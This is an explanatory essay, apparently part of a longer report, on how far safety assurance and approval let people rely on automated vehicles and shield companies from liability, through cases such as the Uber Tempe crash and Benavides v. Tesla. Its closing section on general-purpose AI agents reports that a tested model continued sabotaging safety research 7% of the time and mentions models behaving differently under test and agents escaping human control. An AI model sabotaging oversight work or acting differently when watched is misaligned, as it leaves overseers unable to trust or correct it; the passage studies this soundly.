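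Drivers can also learn to respond to attention reminders without paying attention. In a study of Tesla's Autopilot that The Star describes, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded by nudging the steering wheel, which shows that a driver is awake but not that the driver is watching the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that many soon learned the interval between reminders.

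Better automation may make supervision harder, because the driver has fewer mistakes to catch. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which people watched very short clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

#### Drivers who have to take back control

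A system that lets the driver look away avoids the problem of constant supervision, but the driver must still take over when the system signals. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on how long this takes in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. In one set of 520 cases from the literature, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds, which is well above that mean, but the times are skewed, so some drivers need far longer than average.

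If one driver in 50 needs more than a seven-second warning to take over, and 100,000 cars each give that warning once a week, 2,000 drivers a week will respond too late. A longer warning helps up to a point, but drivers may dismiss a very early one as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin. Until cars can do this well, they need a safe automatic response for when nobody takes over. UN Regulation 157 requires a car to begin this response if the driver doesn't respond, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

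### What British and German law let the user do

The UK Parliament set a fairly clear boundary for a user-in-charge's immunity. The table shows how it applies to someone who is reading while an authorised feature drives the car.

| What happens | Immune from driving offences? |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light | Yes |
| The car drifts into the oncoming lane, and the user takes over and drives as carefully as anyone could expect but still hits another car | Yes |
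| The car asks the user to take over, the time allowed runs out and the car then speeds | No, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unanswered request |
| The user has tampered with the car so that the feature works outside its authorised area | No |
| The car stops where parking is illegal, and the user gets out and leaves it there | No |
| The car enters a toll road and nobody pays | No |

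The second row matters because the car may have created the danger before the user regains control. The immunity still covers offences that result from what the car did, unless the user's own driving afterwards falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributes to the offence.

Anyone who claims the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. A user who instead argues that the car failed to deal safely with an unanswered request to take over only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In either case the user will probably need the car's data, so the protection could be of little use to someone who can't get it.

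Germany allows something similar but expects more of the driver. Since 2017 its Road Traffic Act has let drivers turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls while an approved system drives. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to. They must also take over when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for the system's intended use no longer hold.

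If smoke comes from under the bonnet and the car doesn't prompt the user to take over, the British user keeps the immunity for the way the car drives, while the German driver has to take over. The German rule makes use of a person who may notice something the system hasn't detected. But it would be unfair to let people watch a film and then blame them for missing something they could only have seen through the windscreen. "Obvious" should therefore mean something a person would notice without watching the road, such as smoke, a violent jolt or other drivers sounding their horns.

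### Can the principle of trust cover a machine?

Criminal law in Germany and several other continental countries contains a principle of trust, under which people who behave properly may expect others to do so too, unless there are signs to the contrary. A driver with a green light may assume that cross traffic will stop at red, and isn't negligent for failing to slow down. Courts also apply the principle to teamwork, so a surgeon can normally rely on the anaesthetist to work competently.

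The principle has limits. A driver who sees a car approaching the red light at full speed can't carry on and plead trust, and nobody may assume that a small child will obey traffic rules. It is also little help to people whose job is to catch someone else's mistakes, such as a driving instructor, who can't look out of the side window and then claim to have trusted the learner.

The main objection to extending the reliance principle to machines is that the principle depends on other people having duties. A car can't understand a duty or answer for breaking it, as an anaesthetist can. However, a driver at a green light already relies on a machine, the controller that is supposed to keep the cross traffic's light red. If a fault turns both lights green, few people would call the driver negligent for going. The driver is really trusting the people who designed, installed and maintain the signals,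 all of whom have duties. Similarly, someone who relies on an approved driving system is trusting its manufacturer, the authority that approved it and often an operator.

The principle of trust can extend to a machine that nobody can guarantee, because it requires only a reasonable basis for expecting proper conduct. It has never required certainty even of people, some of whom run red lights. A well-examined approval can provide a reasonable basis. An approval that rested on an unread safety case would be a weaker one, though an ordinary user could hardly be expected to know that the safety case had not been read.

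Signs to the contrary are harder to deal with because an automated car may drive smoothly towards a stopped lorry it hasn't recognised, whereas a drunk driver often weaves before crashing. A user whom the law allows to read while the car drives wouldn't see the lorry either. The principle can therefore cover a machine only if the system clearly warns the user when it needs help and can stop safely if nobody responds. With those safeguards, it makes sense to extend the principle to systems approved to drive without supervision. It should not cover a system that still needs constant supervision, because its user is in much the same position as the driving instructor.

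### The safety driver in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a street in Tempe. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* states that the automated system was controlling the car, with an operator in the driver's seat. The system detected Herzberg but did not stop the car or alert the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

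Fortune (2019) reported that Vasquez was watching a video on a mobile device. According to Fox News, her lawyers disputed this, saying she was looking at Uber's staff messaging app while a television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)).

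Vasquez could not sensibly have invoked a principle of trust, even if Arizona had one. Uber had put her in the car to catch the mistakes of a system still under development. There are two accounts of what she was looking at, and in both she was looking away from the road.

But Uber had also made Vasquez's job harder. Fortune reported that the company had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) distinguish between helping to cause an outcome and having enough control over it to deserve the blame. Vasquez controlled where she looked, but not the staffing, the software or the lack of an alert.

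Punishing inattentive safety drivers may make others put their phones away. But if prosecutors charge only the drivers, a company has less reason to redesign a job that people predictably do badly. It would be fairer to hold the driver responsible for avoidable distraction and the company responsible for staffing, monitoring and warnings. Because the case ended in a plea, no trial court had to decide how much a safety driver may rely on the system.

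### Four conditions for reasonable reliance

Someone who relies on an autonomous system acts reasonably, on this reasoning, if four things are true:

- An authority has approved the system for this use.
- The system is inside its operational design domain (ODD).
- The person hasn't ignored a warning.
- The necessary maintenance and training have been done.

Whether a person may rely on the system also depends on what they could reasonably know. The UK Parliament accepted this for the approval condition when it protected users who don't know that the minister has suspended an authorisation, and the same approach would suit the other conditions.

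#### Approval and warnings

A February 2024 crash in San Antonio bears on two of the conditions. A Ford using BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road, hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver told police he had been glancing at the car's screen for directions to a charging station. His car was legal to use, but nobody had approved it to drive unsupervised, so he could not reasonably rely on it to do so.

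The driver had received two warnings to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked ahead for about one second in total. Another car had just swerved around the Honda, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had a clear view towards the Honda for about 12 seconds.

It is less clear that he ignored the warnings, because a brief glance at the road reset the timer in Ford's monitoring system. A driver could reset it without taking in what was ahead. The condition should therefore require people to deal with the reason for a warning, and manufacturers should not design warnings that people can silence without doing so.

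#### Operation inside the ODD

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla driver died. Autopilot was not designed for roads with cross traffic, but it could still be used there. During the 37 minutes it was on, it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

The driver was relying on the system outside its ODD, like a commander who uses a battlefield-tested weapon on a busy road. But drivers can easily forget or misunderstand such limits, whereas the car can often detect that it is on the wrong kind of road. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards against such use. Ford, for example, restricts hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways. If a manufacturer could cheaply have prevented the feature from switching on, it should bear some of the responsibility when a user relies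 on the feature outside its limits.

Even a map of where hands-free driving is allowed might be too coarse a guide to when a driver may rely on the system. In March 2024, another Ford using BlueCruise killed two people in a Philadelphia work zone. Ford allowed hands-free driving there. The car was travelling at 72 mph where the limit was 45 mph. The NTSB found that the driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending when Newsday reported on it.

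#### Maintenance and training

The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia in 2018 relied on an aircraft with a badly calibrated sensor from a repair company. Boeing had also left MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down, out of the pilots' manuals. Neither the maintenance nor the training was adequate, but the pilots had no good way of knowing this before take-off. They could therefore reasonably rely on the aircraft, but the companies responsible for the sensor and the manuals could not.

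One party can therefore be justified in relying on a system when another party to the same events is not. Passengers whose Waymo taxis got stuck in floodwater had chosen an approved service, had no controls to maintain and had usually received no warning. Waymo knew of earlier strandings, so it had less reason to expect that its taxis would cope with the next flood.

### When marketing overstates the system

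Marketing can undermine all four conditions by giving people a false idea of what they are relying on. A name that suggests full autonomy hides the system's need for supervision, and an advert filmed on a mountain road may suggest that the system works there. Drivers will take a company's warnings less seriously if its executives call them overcautious. Customers may skip the training if the company tells them that the car does everything.

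The NTSB cites a survey of people who owned partly automated cars from three manufacturers. None of the cars could safely drive unsupervised, but the share of owners comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable with this also did more things besides driving while the system was on.

The survey doesn't show how much of this belief came from advertising. The NTSB says marketing may contribute, but found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either Ford crash. The San Antonio driver had covered more than 11,000 miles in his car and understood the system's limits. Honest adverts would help new owners more than experienced drivers who have learned from hundreds of uneventful journeys that they can look away.

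The UK's 2024 Act restricts marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorisation must limit where and when a feature may operate, and specify whether it needs a user-in-charge and how to switch it on. Officials can compare an advert with those terms.

A driver who believed a misleading advert deserves less blame than one who knew the truth, and the manufacturer may have to share the liability, as a Florida jury decided in a case against Tesla in 2025. But the driver's honest mistake doesn't make the car any safer for pedestrians. Hire cars are a particular concern because a customer may have seen the adverts but never opened the manual. The car itself should make clear, before it takes over the steering, whether the driver still has to watch the road.

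## What assurance is worth in court after harm

Suppose one of the example fleet's taxis hits a woman crossing an unlit street at night. The road is dry and the taxi is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph). Its software should detect her 40 metres away but detects her only at 25 metres, so the taxi is still moving at about 24 mph when it hits her and breaks her hip.

The company has a safety case, an independent review and a permit. It also has a note in which a reviewer pointed out that only 300 of the 30,000 night-time test encounters took place on unlit streets. A manager read the note, judged the risk acceptable and kept the taxis on those streets.

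The company wants the court to accept that relying on the assurance was reasonable. The woman did not rely on it and doesn't need to prove that she did. How much the assurance helps the company depends on the type of claim and the country.

### Negligence and the custom of an industry

A company sued for negligence would naturally reply that it followed UL 4600, the standard on safety cases. An American jury could normally consider that compliance, but compliance wouldn't settle the case.

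The classic authority on industry custom is The T.J. Hooper, which a US appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs towing coal barges lost them in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs would have taken shelter if they had received the radio forecasts, but neither had a working receiver. Only one line of tugs supplied its crews with radios, so the owners had done what most of the industry did. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Custom is still useful evidence, since it can show that a precaution was practicable or that many competent people thought it unnecessary. But it isn't conclusive, because an industry could then lower its own duty of care by taking few precautions.

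In a later case, Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the taxis pass 6,000 pedestrians a year on unlit streets, and one late detection in 100 leads to a collision that costs $500,000. The expected harm is $300,000 a year if the taxis detect one pedestrian in 100 too late, which is about the highest rate consistent with 300 clean tests, but only $3,000 if they detect one in 10,000 too late. Staying off those streets at night would cost the company $100,000 a year in lost fares, so whether it should have stayed off them depends on a rate that nobody had measured properly. The woman's lawyers might do best to ask why the company didn't run a few thousand more tests, which the company couldn't answer by showing that it complied with UL 4600.

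American courts mostly treat written standards as they treat custom. *Swords and Shields* (Marchant, 2025) reviews several decades of cases and finds that compliance or non-compliance with a standard is evidence of whether a defendant took care, but is not conclusive. A standard carries more weight if a recognised body wrote it and the whole industry follows it. A judge may exclude a standard that doesn't address the risk that caused the injury. UL 4600 comes from a recognised body, but Marchant found that no maker of automated vehicles had publicly committed to it or to any related safety standard.

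### Design defects in the United States

The woman could also claim that the taxi's design was defective. American states use two tests for this, and some states, including Florida, use both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the danger.

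Few people have any idea how far away a taxi's software should detect a pedestrian in the dark, so her lawyers would probably focus on alternative designs. They might propose a thermal camera, or a lower top speed on unlit streets. The fleet's good overall record isn't a full defense, because a taxi can have fewer crashes than human drivers and still be defective if a cheap change would have prevented this one. But the law doesn't require the safest possible design.

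Product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. As Marchant points out, a jury in a design case still has to decide what was reasonable, and a standard can help it do so. Pennsylvania is an exception. Its Supreme Court held in 2023 that a manufacturer can't use compliance with industry standards as a defence in strict liability cases, because compliance concerns the manufacturer's conduct and the jury has to judge the product.

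#### When federal rules displace a claim

The company might argue pre-emption, meaning that federal law overrides the woman's claim. The federal vehicle safety statute makes this difficult because, under 49 U.S.C. 30103(e), compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Common law here means the judge-made rules on negligence and product liability. The federal standards are therefore usually a minimum.

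The Supreme Court nevertheless blocked a claim in Geier v. American Honda (2000). Alexis Geier had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda with seat belts but no driver's airbag, and argued that every such car should have had one. Federal rules at the time required only some of each manufacturer's cars to have airbags or other automatic protection, because officials wanted manufacturers to introduce a mix of devices gradually. The Court held, five to four, that a duty to fit airbags in every car would have defeated that plan.

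The exception is fairly narrow. In Williamson v. Mazda (2011), the Court allowed a claim about a rear seat that had only a lap belt. Federal rules had let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt, but the Court allowed the claim because preserving that choice was not an important federal aim.

The taxi company can't point to a similar federal plan, because NHTSA has not set a standard for how well an automated system must drive. The absence of a federal rule doesn't usually block a claim. In Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), the Court let a man whose wife had died in a boating accident sue over a missing propeller guard, although the Coast Guard had decided not to require guards. Pre-emption would matter if the woman argued that the taxi needed brighter headlights than federal rules allow, because the company could not legally have fitted them. It could also matter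 if Congress passed H.R. 7390 or a similar bill, depending on which claims the final text preserved.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode its 45 mph limit for that type of road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

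The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor warned McGee about them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla's manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could still switch it on on this road. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months of ownership. He often got around them by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again with Autopilot on.

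Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the four claims before the trial. The claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the system failed because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. The woman hit by the taxi would face the same obstacle. The claim that McGee's car had a manufacturing defect failed because the claimants had no evidence that the car differed from the design Tesla intended, although they suggested that nobody yet knew how to classify mistakes in AI software. A fault that all 200 taxis share would also be a matter of design.

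#### Warnings and company claims

The remaining claims concerned defective design and inadequate warnings. Tesla argued that every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Judge Bloom thought the relevant question was whether people knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she left that question to the jury.

She also found that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than warnings. They told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but not that someone could die if they didn't. The manual included such warnings, but McGee had never read it. In Florida that would normally defeat a claim about warnings, but an expert for the claimants testified that the manual, which drivers read on the touchscreen, was hard to access. The jury could therefore consider whether Tesla was partly responsible for McGee's failure to read it.

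Tesla's publicity mattered even though McGee said Elon Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy the car. Musk said in 2016 that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Florida courts ask whether a danger would be obvious to a reasonable person, and such claims could lead a reasonable person to expect the car to avoid collisions. After the trial, Tesla argued that the jury should not have heard Musk's claims, but Judge Bloom rejected this argument, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026). If the taxi company advertised that its cars can "see in the dark", the injured woman's lawyers could use the advert similarly, even if she had never seen it.

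#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee, who had already settled, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Compensatory damages were $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

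The jurors didn't explain their reasons. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that they accepted the two main theories of defect, namely that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive. The jurors may have taken the warnings seriously, since they put most of the blame on the driver who ignored them, but they don't seem to have accepted that a warning can replace a safeguard the company could have built in. One jury's decision is weak evidence of what other juries would do.

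The punitive damages are the most contested part. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on such damages, argues that they are unjustified when a manufacturer has met industry standards, has tried to reduce the risk or is less to blame than someone else. It believes all three apply to Tesla.

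A Florida appeals court had accepted a similar argument in February 2025 in Tesla v. Banner, another Autopilot case. Judge Bloom thought she had more evidence than that court did. The NTSB had recommended restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla had the technology to do this. The claimants' experts also testified that Cadillac already restricted its system. This is quite close to The T.J. Hooper, where one line of tugs already had radios.

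Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that one manufacturer's practice does not establish an industry custom. They say that these safeguards were not widely available in 2019 and that jurors judge old designs with hindsight. They add that Tesla could have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether, which would be a poor incentive if the technology saves lives.

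They also dispute the amount of punitive damages, which Florida generally caps at three times compensatory damages. The groups propose calculating the cap from Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which gives about $128 million. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which gives $387 million.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal reported that Tesla had argued carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have since asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

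### The European Union's new directive

If the taxi had hit the woman in the EU, she could claim under the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive. A fleet already on the road could still come under the new rules, because a large enough software update can make a vehicle count as a new product.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that a company supplies over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The woman has to prove her injury, a defect and a causal link between them, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer that controlled an update can't escape liability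 by showing that the update introduced the fault after the sale.

Proving a defect in a neural network could cost more than the compensation for her injury, but the directive helps her in two ways. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In some situations, the court must also presume that the taxi was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

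| When the court presumes a defect | How this could happen with the taxi |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | It withholds its test results from unlit streets |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The taxi lacks a safeguard that EU vehicle rules require |
| An obvious malfunction causes the harm in ordinary use | The taxi speeds up as it approaches her |
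| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect is likely | Nobody can explain the late detection, but other taxis have detected people late on the same street |

#### The narrow defence of compliance

The company has a defence if complying with legal requirements made the defect unavoidable. If a regulation required a taxi with a broken camera to stop immediately in its lane, and another car ran into it, the company might have this defence. Type approval wouldn't provide it, because the authority permitted the design but didn't require it. Following a harmonised standard wouldn't either, because doing so is voluntary, even though it creates a presumption of conformity with safety law.

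In most EU countries, manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The reviewer's note would make that argument very hard for the taxi company, because it shows that the company could have investigated the problem by testing on more unlit streets.

### When the safety case becomes evidence

American claimants can usually demand a company's relevant internal documents before trial, although its legal advice is protected and the judge can keep trade secrets confidential. The woman's lawyers would probably ask for the safety case first. The reviewer's note could help either side, since it shows that the company looked for weaknesses, but also that a manager knew about this one and could have dealt with it cheaply.

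Some companies have responded to this risk by controlling what their engineers write. In 2014, US regulators published a 2008 General Motors presentation that advised staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". If the taxi company's reviewers did the same, the note might say only that "further data collection may be beneficial", and the manager might not realise that the taxis could be detecting one pedestrian in 100 too late.

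Under federal rules of evidence, claimants generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. The taxi company can therefore stop driving on unlit streets the next day without strengthening the woman's case. The rule doesn't protect doubts recorded before the accident. Lawmakers could protect those too, as most states do for hospitals' internal peer reviews, but the reviewer's note may be the best evidence of what the company knew. As a compromise, they could require disclosure of the test data and protect the reviewer's opinion of them, although a claimant who couldn't afford an expert might never notice the 300 encounters among 30,000.

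Judges can instead hold missing records against a company. The EU's presumption of defect does this, and American courts can penalise companies that withhold evidence. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes a family's request for a Florida court to impose sanctions that would end the case, alleging that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests. Marquette University Law School reports suggestions at the Benavides trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. Companies have more reason to keep accurate records if they expect gaps to count against them.

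### Suing the certifier

If the taxi company went bankrupt, the woman might sue the assessor who approved its safety case. Thousands of women were in a similar position after French inspectors found in 2010 that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. PIP collapsed, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland replied that PIP had deceived it too.

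The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017, in a German patient's case, that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But it had to take all the necessary steps once it had evidence that the devices might not comply. The patient lost, but in 2020 Germany's highest civil court accepted that a notified body can be liable for breaching duties that exist to protect patients.

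French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal then found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Claimants argued that the certifier could have exposed the fraud by comparing how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it sold.

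Under the 2017 reasoning, an assessor who signed after reading that only 300 of the 30,000 encounters took place on unlit streets would find it hard to avoid liability. An assessor who saw only the total might escape it, which gives assessors a reason not to ask for details. Courts could remove that incentive by treating the failure to ask for basic test data as careless in itself.

Bystanders may find it harder than customers to sue a certifier in the United States. In 1969, a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, because she had relied on its seal of approval when she bought them. The pedestrian did not rely on a seal, so she would have to argue that the assessor owed her a duty of care because careless work would foreseeably endanger people like her.

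Certifiers can pay only a limited amount. An assessor that earns $200,000 for a review can't pay many $500,000 claims. It would need insurance, which would make reviews more expensive but give an insurer a reason to check how well the assessor does its work.

### How much protection compliance should give

A legislature could let compliance decide the case, count as evidence, or make no difference. Each choice affects how carefully companies build their systems, whether injured people are compensated, and how honestly engineers write safety cases.

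#### A full safe harbour

A full safe harbour would protect the taxi company from liability if it had met the official rules. The best argument for this is that a jury sees the woman the taxi hit but not the people a human driver would have hit. Marchant cites research on "betrayal aversion", which suggests that jurors are especially harsh when a product marketed as safer causes harm. Fear of lawsuits could therefore keep a fleet off the road even if it would injure fewer people than human drivers. Specialists at an authority can also compare thousands of situations, whereas a jury considers one.

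This argument depends on the authority having examined the system properly. Under US federal law, usually nobody reads the safety case before deployment, so immunity would reward compliance with rules that don't test how the taxi drives. Even if the rules were good, immunity would leave the company no financial reason to do better than they require.

The woman would also get nothing unless the legislature set up a compensation fund, which could be affordable. If the fleet has eight injury crashes a year at an average cost of $100,000, a levy of eight cents a mile would pay for them.

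If an authority's approval gave a company immunity from lawsuits, its engineers could write more freely, but the company would have a stronger reason to hide problems from that authority. The legislature would therefore have to withdraw the immunity from any company that withheld important evidence. Injured people would then allege that the company had done so, and courts would still have to examine the safety case.

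#### A partial shield and a partial sword

Marchant proposes that a company's compliance with private standards should help its defence and that non-compliance should help the claimant, though neither would settle the case. This builds on existing American law, but Marchant wants courts to give the standards more weight and legislatures to recognise them, especially where punitive damages are at stake. Companies that have so far avoided committing to the standards would then have a reason to adopt them. A jury could still find that the whole industry had fallen behind, as Hand did in 1932.

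Marchant acknowledges several difficulties. The five major safety standards for automated vehicles cover different matters, and it isn't clear how much protection a company deserves for following three of them. Industry experts write much of the standards' text and may favour their employers, although other people can take part. Nobody certified compliance with any of these standards when Marchant was writing, so jurors would have to work out whether a company had complied.

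UL 4600 also sets no pass mark, so compliance with it is better evidence about the company's conduct than about the taxi. This suggests using the shield mainly against punitive damages, which depend on conduct.

The partial shield has little effect on compensation. The woman can still win, but she needs experts and a long trial, and she may get a smaller settlement if the company has followed the standards.

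The effect on candour depends on how courts treat a company that knew about a problem. Marchant notes that some courts have awarded punitive damages against companies that met a standard but knew of a remaining danger and did nothing. A court that counted every recorded doubt as knowledge of a danger would punish the most honest companies. Courts should consider what the company did next. Running more tests, restricting the taxis, or deciding with reasons that further precautions weren't practicable should strengthen its defence, but a manager's signature without reasons should not.

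#### Strict liability whatever the assurance

The company could instead pay for every injury its taxis cause, however good its safety case. It earns the fares, controls the software and can buy insurance, whereas the pedestrian can do little about the risk. She would be paid without having to prove that a neural network was defective.

This can also encourage care without a court having to decide how much care is enough. In the earlier example, better side sensors for the whole fleet cost $200,000 and prevented eight injury crashes over four years. If the company pays $100,000 for each crash, the sensors save it $800,000 in payments, so it will want to fit them. It also has to pay for crashes that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, which discourages it from running taxi journeys that aren't worth the risk.

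The main objection to strict liability is that it could make the safer service more expensive. Suppose human taxi drivers would have ten injury crashes a year and be at fault in five, while driverless taxis would have eight. The human drivers' employer would pay for five crashes, and the driverless company would pay for all eight. Some customers might then choose the more dangerous taxi because it was cheaper. Legislators could avoid this by applying the same rule to every taxi company.

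Strict liability gives the company one less reason to hide doubts, because the woman's compensation no longer depends on what the company knew. The reviewer's note would still matter if she sought punitive damages, so it makes sense to combine strict liability for compensation with Marchant's partial shield against punishment.

Britain already has part of such a system. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people it injures. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The safety case would become evidence in a dispute between two companies that can both afford experts to read it.

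## Applying the same method to general-purpose AI agents

A driverless taxi does one job, but a software agent built on a general-purpose AI model might repair a database and then answer customers' emails, choosing its own steps and running programs. Its developer still has to justify the claim that it will behave acceptably, and a court may still ask whether someone was right to rely on it. But the developer lacks much of what made the taxi company's argument manageable.

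### What is missing

Engineers can draw the taxis' operational design domain (ODD) on a map and stop the cars from leaving it. A general-purpose agent has no natural ODD because its users decide what to ask for. Often its only limits are written instructions, which the agent itself has to interpret.

The harms are also hard to list. An agent with access to a company's computers could delete records, leak them, pay a false invoice or break into someone else's network, and every new tool adds more possible harms. Developers' safety arguments mostly cover a few catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and agents that escape human control. Even a sound argument about those harms may have no bearing on whether the agent will pay a false invoice.

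Nobody records how often human programmers sabotage the systems they maintain, so there is no human accident rate to compare agents with. Even matching a careful person's error rate might not be enough, because exposure matters, as it did for the shuttle fleet. An agent that does serious harm once in a million tasks will do so about ten times a day if people give it ten million tasks a day.

Developers release new versions of AI agents faster than researchers can study the old ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a model that Anthropic had released in June. When they reported in October, they could already compare it with three newer Anthropic models.

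One response is to assess the company at intervals instead of each release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. This resembles an audit of a carmaker's safety management system. Periodic assessment suits companies that change their models every few weeks, but it can miss a dangerous model introduced between assessments.

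The basic steps of stating a claim, supporting it with evidence and looking for reasons to doubt it still apply to general-purpose agents. The difficulty is finding a claim that the evidence can support.

### Four ways to argue that a frontier model is safe

*How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments for the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models, into four types.

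| Type | Main claim | Evidence it needs | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause the harm, even if someone wants it to | Failed attempts at tasks easier than the real thing | Better tools or instructions that make it succeed |
| Control | The model could cause the harm, but safeguards would stop it | Determined attempts by a test team to get past the safeguards | An attack the team didn't think of |
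| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but won't try | Good behaviour in varied situations, and some understanding of why | A model that behaves differently in tests |
| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges the model safe | Proof that the adviser is honest and competent | A fault that the adviser and the model share |

Real arguments often mix these types. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its second review also drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and passages missing from the published report. An outsider with only that report could not have checked the argument nearly as well.

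There is less evidence of trustworthiness. UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotaging safety research, and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI urged caution about both results, partly because its tests covered few kinds of misbehaviour.

### An inability argument and its weakest premise

Suppose a developer claims that its new agent can't take over a well-defended company's network. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a pattern for such arguments, which starts from the ways an attack could happen and ends with test results. A simple version has four premises:

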